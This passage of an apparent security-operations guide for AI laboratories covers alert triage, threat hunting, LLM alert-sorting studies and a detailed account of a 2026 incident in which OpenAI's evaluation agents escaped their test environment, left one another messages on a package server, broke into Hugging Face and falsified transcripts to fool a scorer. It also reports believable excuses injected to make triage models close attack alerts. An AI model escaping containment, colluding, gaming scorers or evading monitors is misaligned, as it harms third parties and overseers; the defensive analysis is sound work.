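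| Has this person done it before, or have their peers? | Behavioural baseline | The team does it every week | Nobody in the team has ever done it |
| What happened before and after under the same identity? | Process, control-plane, storage and network records | A job failed, then restarted | The account searched for secrets, then built an archive |
| What could it reach? | Permissions and network rules | Test data | Weights, credentials or security settings |

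The first question is who is using the account, because the answers to the other questions depend on it. If an intruder has taken over a researcher's session, the researcher's good record is not evidence that the activity is legitimate.

An explanation should come from a system that the person running the command can't edit. A ticket number typed into a command proves nothing until the analyst opens the ticket and checks the account, server and time. A missing explanation is weaker evidence of an intrusion than it seems, because people often change systems without announcing it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports an interview with an analyst who had seen a huge amount of unfamiliar network traffic. The network team knew nothing about the traffic, which came from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned to the analysts.

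An analyst can often learn more from the events before and after an alert than from the command itself. CISA describes intruders who used PsExec to delete a traffic-forwarding rule on another machine, which an administrator might also do during routine cleanup. Process records show the full command, login records show which account received special privileges, and network records show where the connection came from. The analyst could then search for when the rule was created and find that the same account had added it a week earlier without a ticket.

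The account's access determines how urgent the case is. An odd command can wait until morning if it ran on a machine that holds only test data, but not if that machine can read the model weights.

An analyst may escalate after a single bad answer but should answer all five questions before closing an alert. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, explains that a false alarm wastes an analyst's time, whereas a missed attack lets the intruder stay and perhaps steal data.

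### Asking the account owner

The account owner can often explain an alert in a minute. But an intruder who controls the account may also control its email and chat, and would use them to confirm that the activity is legitimate. The analyst should therefore phone the owner on a number from the personnel records, or speak to them in person. The analyst should place the call rather than accept one, because software can imitate voices.

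An open question such as "What were you working on last night?" works best because the owner has to supply details that the analyst can check. "Did you run this storage command?" is too easy to answer with a quick yes.

If the owner is the suspect, the analyst should not question them, because that would warn them and they might delete files, as Ding did. The analyst should instead preserve the records and take the matter to a small group that includes a lawyer and someone from human resources. The owner is a likely suspect when the action came from their own laptop, after a normal login, and sent files to a personal account. If it isn't yet clear whether the suspect is the owner or an outsider, the analyst can ask the on-call engineer a neutral question, such as whether the team had any work planned that night.

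For an AI agent, the person to ask is whoever started the run. The agent's own explanation is only another record to check.

### A storage command at 2 a.m.

Suppose that at 2:07 a.m., someone using a researcher's account starts copying a finished 2 TB model with the cloud provider's command-line tool. The SIEM raises an alert two minutes later because the read matches no approved job or ticket. The copy will take 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, and about 375 GB has already been copied when an analyst opens the alert at 2:12.

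The analyst first checks the destination, because it determines how much time is left. If the files are leaving the laboratory, the analyst should block the transfer immediately and investigate afterwards. Here they are going to a working disk on the cluster, so the thief, if there is one, still has to send them out of the laboratory. At an outbound limit of 1 Gbit/s, that would take another 4.4 hours, or 1.1 hours if the files were reduced to a quarter of their size.

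| Check | Evidence for closing the alert | Evidence for escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ben signed in at 2:01 from his company laptop with his security key | Ben's afternoon session reappeared at 1:38 on a machine he has never used |
| Explanation | His test job failed at 1:52 and the scheduler sent him a message | None of his jobs failed, and he is on holiday |
| History | He made the same copy after six earlier failures | Nobody on his team has copied a finished model by hand |
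| Before | He opened the failed job's log | The account listed three other projects' folders and read a stored secret |
| After | The job restarts at 2:36 and reads the copy | A script shrinks the weights and splits them into 200 files |
| Reach | The machine has no route out of the cluster | The machine can reach the internet through a forgotten proxy |
| Ben's answer by phone | He describes the failed job before the analyst mentions it | He was asleep |

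No single entry in the last column proves an intrusion, since Ben may have borrowed a machine. But a session that moved to another machine and a search through other projects are together enough to justify escalation before anyone has contacted Ben.

If the evidence supports closing the alert, the analyst should write down the cause and the records that confirmed it. The team could then change the rule to allow copies made by a job's owner within an hour of the job failing. An intruder with Ben's account could make a job fail on purpose, so this exception should apply only to copies that stay on the cluster and within the same project.

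The hardest case is when the activity comes from the right laptop, but no failed job explains it and Ben doesn't answer. The analyst can't close the alert, but has too little evidence to treat Ben as a thief. A reasonable response is to block the machine's outgoing connections, leave Ben's account working, wake the on-call security lead and keep trying to reach Ben.

### Watching the intruder or cutting off access

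Once the team has confirmed an intrusion, it may want to watch the intruders for a while before acting. A state group may hold several accounts, and if the team disables one, the group could switch to another and hide better. Watching can reveal the other accounts and what the group wants.

The team has much less time to watch an intruder who is stealing weights, because the laboratory can't undo a completed copy. The team should therefore watch only if the intruder can't finish one. CISA suggests a middle course of reducing the affected accounts' privileges to contain the intruder without alerting them. A laboratory could also slow the outgoing connection until the copy would take months, which the intruder might blame on a bad network.

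Even a small chance of theft justifies a cheap precaution. Suppose that blocking one machine's outgoing connections for an hour costs $500 in lost work, and that a theft would cost $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4. If the block would prevent the theft, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft exceeds about one in 156,000. Stopping a training run on 10,000 machines for an hour, at an assumed $20 per machine, costs $200,000 and is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds one in 390. The actual loss is hard to estimate, since the laboratory keeps its own copy of the model, but whatever its size, stopping the run requires a chance of theft 400 times higher than blocking the machine does.

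Human review may be too slow for the fastest thefts. In Canale's simulated company, people who reviewed every alert took a median of 28.7 minutes to contain an attack, slightly longer than the copying took in Ben's case. Software that acted on a language model's verdicts took 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 for the human reviewers, and two of its 16 daily actions interrupted harmless work. Automatic action is therefore best limited to a few steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a large transfer from the weight store.

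The analyst on duty also needs permission to act. An analyst at a company that monitors other firms' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications. If a laboratory had the same arrangement, an intruder could steal its model weights while the analyst waited for someone to return a call.

When the team removes the intruder, it should close every known route at the same time. CISA advises finding the most privileged account the intruder controlled and resetting the accounts within its reach. If the intruder copied the Windows account database, every user needs a new password. Administrators must also twice reset the password of the account that signs Windows login tickets, because Windows remembers the previous one. In cloud systems, they should also cancel open sessions and temporary credentials, since these may survive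 a password change.

### Searching without an alert

Some intruders never trigger an alert. In threat hunting, analysts assume that an intruder is already inside and search for the traces that a particular method would leave. For example, they might hypothesize that someone has stolen a service account's credential and is using it from a machine where that service doesn't run.

The query below tests it. The table names are illustrative.

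```sql
SELECT c.account, c.source_host,
       MIN(c.time) AS first_seen,
       COUNT(*) AS calls
FROM control_plane_calls AS c
LEFT JOIN approved_hosts AS a       -- where each service should run
  ON a.account = c.account
 AND a.host = c.source_host
WHERE c.account_type = 'service'
  AND c.time >= CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '1' YEAR
  AND a.host IS NULL                -- keep only unapproved machines
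GROUP BY c.account, c.source_host
ORDER BY calls;                     -- rarest first
```

Each row shows a service account and an unapproved machine that used it. Many rows will have ordinary causes, such as a retired machine that is no longer in the inventory. A storage account that made 11 calls from an engineer's workstation over three nights is worth checking with the five questions. The search covers a year because espionage often goes unnoticed for months. If the results are useful, the team can run the query every day as a policy rule.

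Before trusting an empty result, the hunters should check that the query finds a harmless test call from an unapproved machine.

Hunters should also inspect the machines themselves. CISA warns that intruders can create Windows services and scheduled tasks by editing the registry, the database of system settings, without producing the usual log events. It recommends checking Linux machines for unfamiliar scheduled jobs. It also suggests looking for logins during an employee's planned holiday, and for connections made directly to an IP address without first looking up a domain name. Hunters should record which systems they have searched and any questions they couldn't resolve, so that the next search can build on their work.

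### How well analysts judge alerts

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false. The researchers interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres and surveyed 20 practitioners. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

Interviewees attributed most false alarms to what one called "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matches activity that has a business reason. For instance, a furniture seller set off an alarm for database attacks whenever it sold a "drop table", because the same words form a command that deletes data. Better matching would fix that rule, but to understand why an administrator copied a file, analysts need to know about the organisation's work.

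More recent evidence suggests that analysts often reach the right verdict without knowing why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European centre 30 minutes to judge six past cases from their own network. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but they correctly explained fewer than 40% of their correct verdicts. In a case involving developers' network traffic, 11 analysts recognised the false alarm but only one could explain it.

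Experience and confidence didn't reliably predict good explanations. The best analysts compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the inventory of machines and searched for related events. One of the weakest finished early, felt very confident and ignored details such as addresses. Several participants complained that information was missing when it was available, which suggests they couldn't find it quickly enough. A laboratory could have software collect the answers to the five questions before an analyst opens the alert.

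Two of the six cases were real attacks, and analysts identified them in 19 of 24 judgements, or 79%. According to *SIR-Bench*, experienced analysts identify about 85 to 90% of real attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. These figures do not show how analysts would perform on an AI cluster, where harmless work is much more varied.

### Language models that sort alerts

Language models can read far more alerts than people can, but test results differ on how safely the models close them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 alerts and 25 deeper investigations. Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than older ones but still had a lot of room for improvement. Each alert came with a relevant recording of network traffic, so the models didn't have to decide where to look.

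Models did badly when they had to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, access to a working SIEM and 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

The models often treated an empty search as proof that the activity was harmless. With one method, GPT-4.1 dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned records. Asking it to review its own work made the results worse. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. Four of the five methods also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a careful analyst should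 retrieve more before closing one.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among separate agents. One investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18% of all alerts to analysts. The test was easier than that result suggests, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have done slightly better, without a language model. Only two attack alerts involved someone gaining higher privileges, so the test provides little evidence about how well the system detects intruders who use administration tools.

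Canale tested newer models on more varied simulated attacks. The models removed about 90% of false alarms from the analysts' queue, but they also removed many of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Gemini 4 removed 12 (31%) and a cheaper Gemini model removed 17 (44%). The cheaper model found fewer attacks when it lacked the tables that link people, devices and services, so good identity records help models as well as analysts.

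An intruder can also write text that the model will read, for example in a command, a file name or the reason for an access request. Crude instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" almost never worked in Canale's tests. Believable excuses worked better, such as a note that the operations team had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair. Among attacks the models would otherwise have kept open, the first excuse made Gemini 4 close 17% and the cheaper model 22%. After eight attempts, the cheaper model had closed 56%. The simulated attacker could see each verdict before trying again, which a real intruder usually couldn't, so the first-attempt figures are probably more realistic.

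In Canale's best arrangement, high-risk alerts go directly to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only if it reports at least 90% confidence. In three simulated companies, this cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and none of the 25 attacks left to Gemini 4 were missed, but four attacks were missed in three new companies. The confidence requirement also fails with some models, because small ones that Canale had trained for the task reported 90% confidence in every answer.

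For alerts about weights or credentials, a laboratory should let a model gather evidence and suggest a verdict, but have a person decide whether to close the alert. An approval should count only if the model finds it in the ticket system.

### Privacy and trust

An analyst who works through the five questions learns when colleagues work, where they log in from and which personal accounts they use. Most of these people have done nothing wrong. A laboratory with 2,000 employees that investigated 30 alerts a day would examine about 11,000 a year, or more than five per employee. If analysts contacted the account's owner about one alert in ten, each employee would hear from them roughly every two years on average.

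The laboratory should tell employees in advance what it records, how long it keeps the records and who may search them. It can do this without revealing alert thresholds or the locations of decoys. Analysts should start with times, devices and file sizes, and get approval from someone outside the security team before they read private messages. The laboratory should also log the analysts' own searches, because a curious analyst could spy on a colleague, and an intruder could use an analyst's account to learn what the defenders watch.

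Managers shouldn't use these records to judge how hard people work. If they do, employees have a reason to move their work to private devices, where the security team can't monitor it. Staff who expect fair treatment are also more likely to admit that they typed a password into a fake login page, which may be the earliest warning the laboratory gets. After a harmless alert, the analyst should tell the owner what happened and thank them for their help.

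Laws on monitoring employees vary by place, so a laboratory with offices in several places needs legal advice before it starts monitoring. It can record AI agents in much more detail than employees, although the agents' transcripts include whatever people typed to them. Giving agents their own identities also protects privacy, because the laboratory can watch every command an agent runs without watching its owner as closely.

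## The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published detailed accounts, so readers can trace the alerts at an AI laboratory and see what staff decided about each one.

The intrusion was only partly an example of living off the land. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which OpenAI had asked to demonstrate their hacking skills. They exploited previously unknown software flaws, and also used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and ordinary tools such as a command line, Python and Kubernetes. Several of their most important steps, such as creating an administrator account, reading stored secrets and joining a VPN, are things administrators also do.

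The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal OpenAI package server that ran JFrog's Artifactory. They found a way to reach the internet through this server. They also used it to leave notes for one another, in files and later in folder names.

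### What OpenAI recorded and decided

The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who or what noticed | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory, two weeks after posting their first message there | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some disallowed internet access | OpenAI reports no decision |
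| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and the research network recorded a port sweep (a search for machines and services that respond) | A security monitoring tool raised an alert about the port sweep on June 27 | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable | Monitoring raised an alert, and responders found an unauthorised user and programs the agents had installed | They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new server |
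| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations, and agents reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert | The evaluations continued |
| July 11–13 | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Hugging Face cut off access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unknown AI agents | OpenAI's staff learned of the announcement | They asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
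| July 19 | Agents spread through OpenAI's own research systems | The monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Staff at both companies compared what they had found | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and blocked ExploitGym entirely |

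Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

### What caught each signal

People noticed the activity in late May. A policy rule on Artifactory's traffic could have caught it sooner, because a package server needs to contact only a short list of software sources. The same rule on the agents' machines would not have flagged anything, because those machines connected only to Artifactory, as OpenAI intended.

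Some agents also had permission to browse the web through a separate OpenAI service, and on May 26 they used it and someone else's exposed credential to create a repository on Hugging Face. To detect this, the laboratory would have needed a rule about the action, such as an alert when an agent whose task only requires reading web pages starts writing to them. A rule about destinations would not have helped, because Hugging Face was a reasonable site for the agents to visit.

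OpenAI doesn't describe the detector that caught the port sweep of June 27, but it was probably a fixed rule, because software can detect a sweep by counting the machines or services a program tries to reach. By then the agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory. New administrator accounts on a package server are rare, so a rule that checked each one for a matching ticket would have raised few false alarms.

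The discovery on July 5 was largely luck. The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working, and responders found the intrusion while restoring the service. Less active agents might have kept their administrator rights for much longer.

On July 19 the tool reported "unusual" requests, which suggests it used a behavioural baseline, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The requests came from Artifactory's identities, which suit a baseline because their work is regular.

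### Why nobody stopped the run in June

The June 27 alert was correct, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff then wrongly advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A likely one is that people expect agents to scan networks and attack software during a hacking test. But the test only explains attacks on the program each agent was assigned, not a scan of the wider research network or messages to agents in other runs.

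A laboratory can prepare for this by recording the permitted scope of every run before it starts. For ExploitGym, the scope might include only the assigned target and downloads from the package server. The security team could then silence alerts about scanning and hacking tools inside the target's network and keep those alerts active everywhere else.

A baseline built from earlier runs might have been misleading. Agents first wrote an unauthorised file to Artifactory on April 20, so by late June earlier runs already included such writes. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model involved.

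Comparing agents with their peers would probably have worked better. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the main message board. Agents posted each message by creating a folder, and the first 50 or so agents posted more than 1,000 messages within a few hours. A count of new folders per hour on the package server might have revealed the board on its first evening.

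The laboratory could also have predicted which agents to watch. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. A team with limited time could therefore start by checking long runs that are making no progress, and remove tasks it knows are impossible.

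OpenAI's staff also failed to connect what different people knew. One team had seen the message board in late May, and responders found it again on June 27. But when the leaders of detection and response dealt with the July outage, they did not know about the board or did not understand its importance. They closed the routes that the agents had used to gain administrator rights, but agents could still leave messages on the new server. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had set up a new board by the next day. A search of past alerts for the name "Artifactory" would probably have found the June case while the server was still offline.

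### Shared and anonymous credentials

OpenAI had given many of its research jobs the same Artifactory credential. The credential allowed agents to write files, so they could post their first messages without breaking into anything. Sharing it also made the server's records much less useful, since hundreds of agents appeared under one name. On June 26, agents used this ordinary credential to start an attack that gave them administrator rights.

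OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July, but agents then obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. These tokens help an analyst even less than a shared credential does. The second message board required only the permissions for installing packages.

The per-run identities recommended earlier, with permission only to download packages, would have made the first message board harder to start, but they wouldn't have stopped agents from exploiting an unknown flaw. On July 13 the agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its access tokens, and could then forge administrator tokens that the server accepted. Defenders can look for forged tokens by comparing the tokens in use with the server's list of tokens it has issued, provided an intruder can't edit that list.

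Hugging Face had a similar weakness. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* mentions a shared credential that belonged to `system:masters`, the Kubernetes group with unrestricted control of a cluster.

### From alert to shutdown on July 19

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. The agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems between those times.

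At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's central store. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, although OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with monitoring. By 16:00 the agents had full control of a machine in the cluster, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account on Artifactory. Responders deleted that account eight hours later, along with others. In total, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards.

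The first alert showed Artifactory's identities, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. If each run had used a separate identity, they might have known within minutes which run to pause. OpenAI then had to rebuild a cluster, and pausing an evaluation takes much less work than that.

It took another day to link the activity to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

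The companies had been in contact since July 17, but OpenAI was then asking because it might have been a victim. Hugging Face's announcement had described thousands of actions by an autonomous agent system that seemed to be built on software for security research. A laboratory that runs such agents should search its own outgoing traffic after an announcement like that. If the two companies had compared server names and account names on July 17, they might have found the connection three days earlier, before the agents read OpenAI's secrets.

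Shutting everything down took longer still. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the main model and closely related models had stopped, but on July 29 they found another version still running. To contain an agent, a laboratory needs a complete list of where its models run.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

The agents entered through Hugging Face's data-processing system, using malicious datasets that first made its machines reveal files and later run commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's anomaly-detection system was the first to detect the attack. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records, and the connection between several signals revealed the intrusion.

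This result is encouraging for combining weak signals, but it is hard to judge. Hugging Face doesn't say how many false alarms the system raises, when the first useful signal appeared, or whether the language model contributed more than a simpler score would have.

How long it took anyone to act is also uncertain. The first confirmed command ran on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and the last action the company recovered came about 46 hours later, on Monday. The blog post *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* ("Why didn't 17,000 actions wake the on-call engineer?") (knightmare, 2026) claims that Hugging Face's tools had connected some of the signals but the alert never reached on-call staff, though it offers no evidence. The claim is consistent with one change Hugging Face announced, which was to make sure that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

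OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in a single container to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours that weekend. They then controlled the machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which an installed program checked for new instructions every five seconds. A rule that flagged connections to unfamiliar addresses would have missed this, because these machines handle Hugging Face datasets all day. The regular checks were more suspicious, since one every five seconds is 17,280 a day, and few ordinary processing jobs would read the same small file that often.

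Simple rules could also have raised alarms at both companies. The table lists the first event each rule should have caught, based on the times in OpenAI's report.

| Rule | First event it should catch (UTC) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The package server contacts an address outside its approved list | May 26, 18:24 | More than six weeks before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's machines |
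| Someone creates an administrator account on the package server without a ticket | June 26, 20:28 | Almost nine days before responders found the compromise |
| A request to reach the internet through the new package server fails | July 6, 12:56 | 35 hours before agents next got through |
| An account reads cluster secrets that its job doesn't require | July 11, no later than 19:32 | About 43 hours before the last recovered action |
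| A device that the company never issued joins its VPN | July 12, 22:59 | Almost two hours before agents copied private source code |

Good rules are easy to choose after the fact, and nobody has published how many false alarms these would have raised. The rule about secrets would need careful exceptions, but the others concern events that should be rare on a well-run network. The new server blocked the attempts covered by the third rule, so OpenAI's repair had worked so far. But those attempts also showed that an agent was still looking for a way out a day before the evaluations resumed.

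Decoy credentials would have had a good chance of exposing the agents, because they gathered every credential they could find and often tested them within hours. The agents were also looking for material connected with the test they were taking. The only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. A fake answer file would therefore be a sensible decoy wherever a laboratory runs evaluations.

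### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face reports that it recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and the last at 14:14 on July 13. This averages about 160 an hour for four and a half days. The early actions came before the agents entered Hugging Face's own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the timeline, which includes these figures.

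Much of this evidence came from the intruders' own logs. The agents had taken over a rented machine outside both companies and used it as a base. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs they had left there and matched them with records from its own machines. Defenders can't count on recovering an intruder's logs. If the agents had deleted theirs or kept them out of reach, Hugging Face would have had only its own records.

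Hugging Face used language models to read the logs, build a timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, separate real damage from decoy activity and decode most of the encrypted programs. It estimates that this took hours, where people would usually have needed days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models over the internet, sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that Hugging Face has since joined an OpenAI programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

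Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and to test it, before they need it. An AI laboratory has its own models, but its security team may face the same safeguards as customers when using them. The team should give the model it plans to use a past attack log and check whether the model refuses. It should also have a second model from another source ready, in case the laboratory's own model is suspected of involvement, as it was at OpenAI.

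Defenders have more work to do as the number of an intruder's actions grows. In a passage from the timeline quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face points out that agents can test more routes than people can, replace failed routes faster and leave far more evidence for defenders to interpret.

### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", so the company's records apparently did not show how many intruders there were.

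The two accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents thought their tasks were impossible, so they looked for a way to make a cheat pass as a real solution. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents.

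The agents wrote down their intentions, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have provided much clearer evidence than a network sensor, which can only record that one machine connected to another.

The agents' transcripts were a less trustworthy record of their actions. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsified entries. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the steps that set up the trick remained visible, but the researchers could have missed more elaborate ones.

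OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but a laboratory should plan for altered transcripts. Analysts who check a transcript against process records should ideally take those records from a sensor outside the machine that runs the agent, because these agents had broken out of their containers to alter the results.

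The amount of text was a problem for the investigators, as it would be for any security team, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The investigators describe the agents as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and they missed some of the falsified entries that people later noticed.

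### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and cut most outgoing connections. It is also adding decoys, sensors on individual machines, and automatic tests that its controls still work. It plans to apply the same basic monitoring of identities, networks and control planes to all its research systems, which should make an unmonitored package server less likely.

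The largest change to monitoring is that OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and evaluation of its leading models. It had previously focused this monitoring on agents that write code for its staff. A language model or other software checks the reasoning for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

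Under the new pause rule, staff would need evidence that a run was safe before letting it continue. On June 27, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Pausing an hour after the first sign would also have been much faster than the response on July 19, but an intruder with a fast connection could still copy a set of weights in that time.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also tested a second model that reviews an agent's riskier commands before they run, and found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Both claims are plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like, and it gives no false-alarm rate for either system.

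That rate could decide whether the pause rule lasts. Suppose a laboratory starts 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises its highest alert for one in 100. The monitor would page staff 200 times, and if each check took 30 minutes, they would spend 100 hours on harmless runs. They would soon be tempted to assume the next alert was harmless too, as the staff on call in June may have done.

A laboratory can also monitor the reasoning only of agents that it runs itself. Defenders won't see the reasoning of an agent that a criminal or state team brings, so they would still depend on records of accounts, commands and connections. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

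METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigation at OpenAI was narrower than METR's proposal because the agreed scope left out the company's safeguards and response. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has publicly examined why the June alert didn't stop the run.

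## Testing whether the detection works

OpenAI's monitoring raised a correct alert in June 2026, but staff let the evaluation run. A laboratory can attack its own systems and record what happens, to look for such weaknesses before an intruder finds them. CISA considers regular tests of live settings essential, because neither default settings nor a vendor's assurances are enough to defend a particular network.

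### Three kinds of test

The easiest method is to replay single techniques. A script performs one step of an intrusion, such as listing a cluster's secrets, and the team checks whether the log record arrived and the right alert followed. A team can run hundreds of these tests a day and repeat them after every software update, so the tests are useful for finding broken rules and missing logs. But because each action happens alone, they don't test whether analysts would connect several weak signals.

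Picus, which sells attack-simulation software, ran more than 338 million simulated attacks on live networks in the first half of 2026. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports that security products blocked 69% of the actions. When the software acted as an intruder already inside the network, the products blocked only 37%, and they stopped about 10% of attempts to map the network. An intruder with legitimate tools spends much of the early stage mapping the network. However, blocking is a stricter measure than detection, because a product can raise an alert about a query without stopping it.

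In a purple-team exercise, the attackers tell the defenders what they did, and both sides look for it in the records. If they can't find it, they fix the logging or the detection rule and try again. This is probably the fastest way to improve detection, but it measures detection poorly because the defenders know when and where to look.

Only a few people know about an unannounced red-team operation. The attackers choose their own route and sometimes take months, while the defenders do their usual work. This is the best test of the whole process, including whether anyone reads an alert on a Saturday. It is expensive, so a laboratory will run too few to calculate a detection rate.

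### What CISA's red teams found

CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments start with an unannounced operation and end with a joint exercise. In 2023 a team tested a large federal agency for about eight months. It got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, a phishing email. It then found a file of privileged passwords on an open network share, took control of the Windows network and moved into another organisation's systems. According to CISA, the defenders did not recognise any of this as an intrusion in the first five months. The testers then told them about it.

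The testers used SSH, valid accounts, scheduled jobs and Windows services, but also more than seven different remote-control programs. The operation therefore only partly lived off the land, and it left the agency more conventional signs of intrusion to find than a purely living-off-the-land operation would have.

The organization's security software quarantined several of the testers' programs, including the one from the phishing email, but staff didn't always review the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network activity without the security team knowing. The testers could see the investigation from inside the machines, so they reinstalled their access in a different place. When a bug in one of their programs caused 8 GB of continuous traffic in an afternoon, no tool flagged it as unusual.

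Many of the agency's rules targeted particular tools. After finding one of the testers' programs, the defenders wrote rules that detected several similar files but nothing from the other six families. Another rule checked for `sc.exe`, a program that can create Windows services, instead of the event that records a new service. The testers could also read the monitoring rules and their exceptions, so they knew where to put files without being detected. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so records of the first steps could have been deleted before anyone looked for them.

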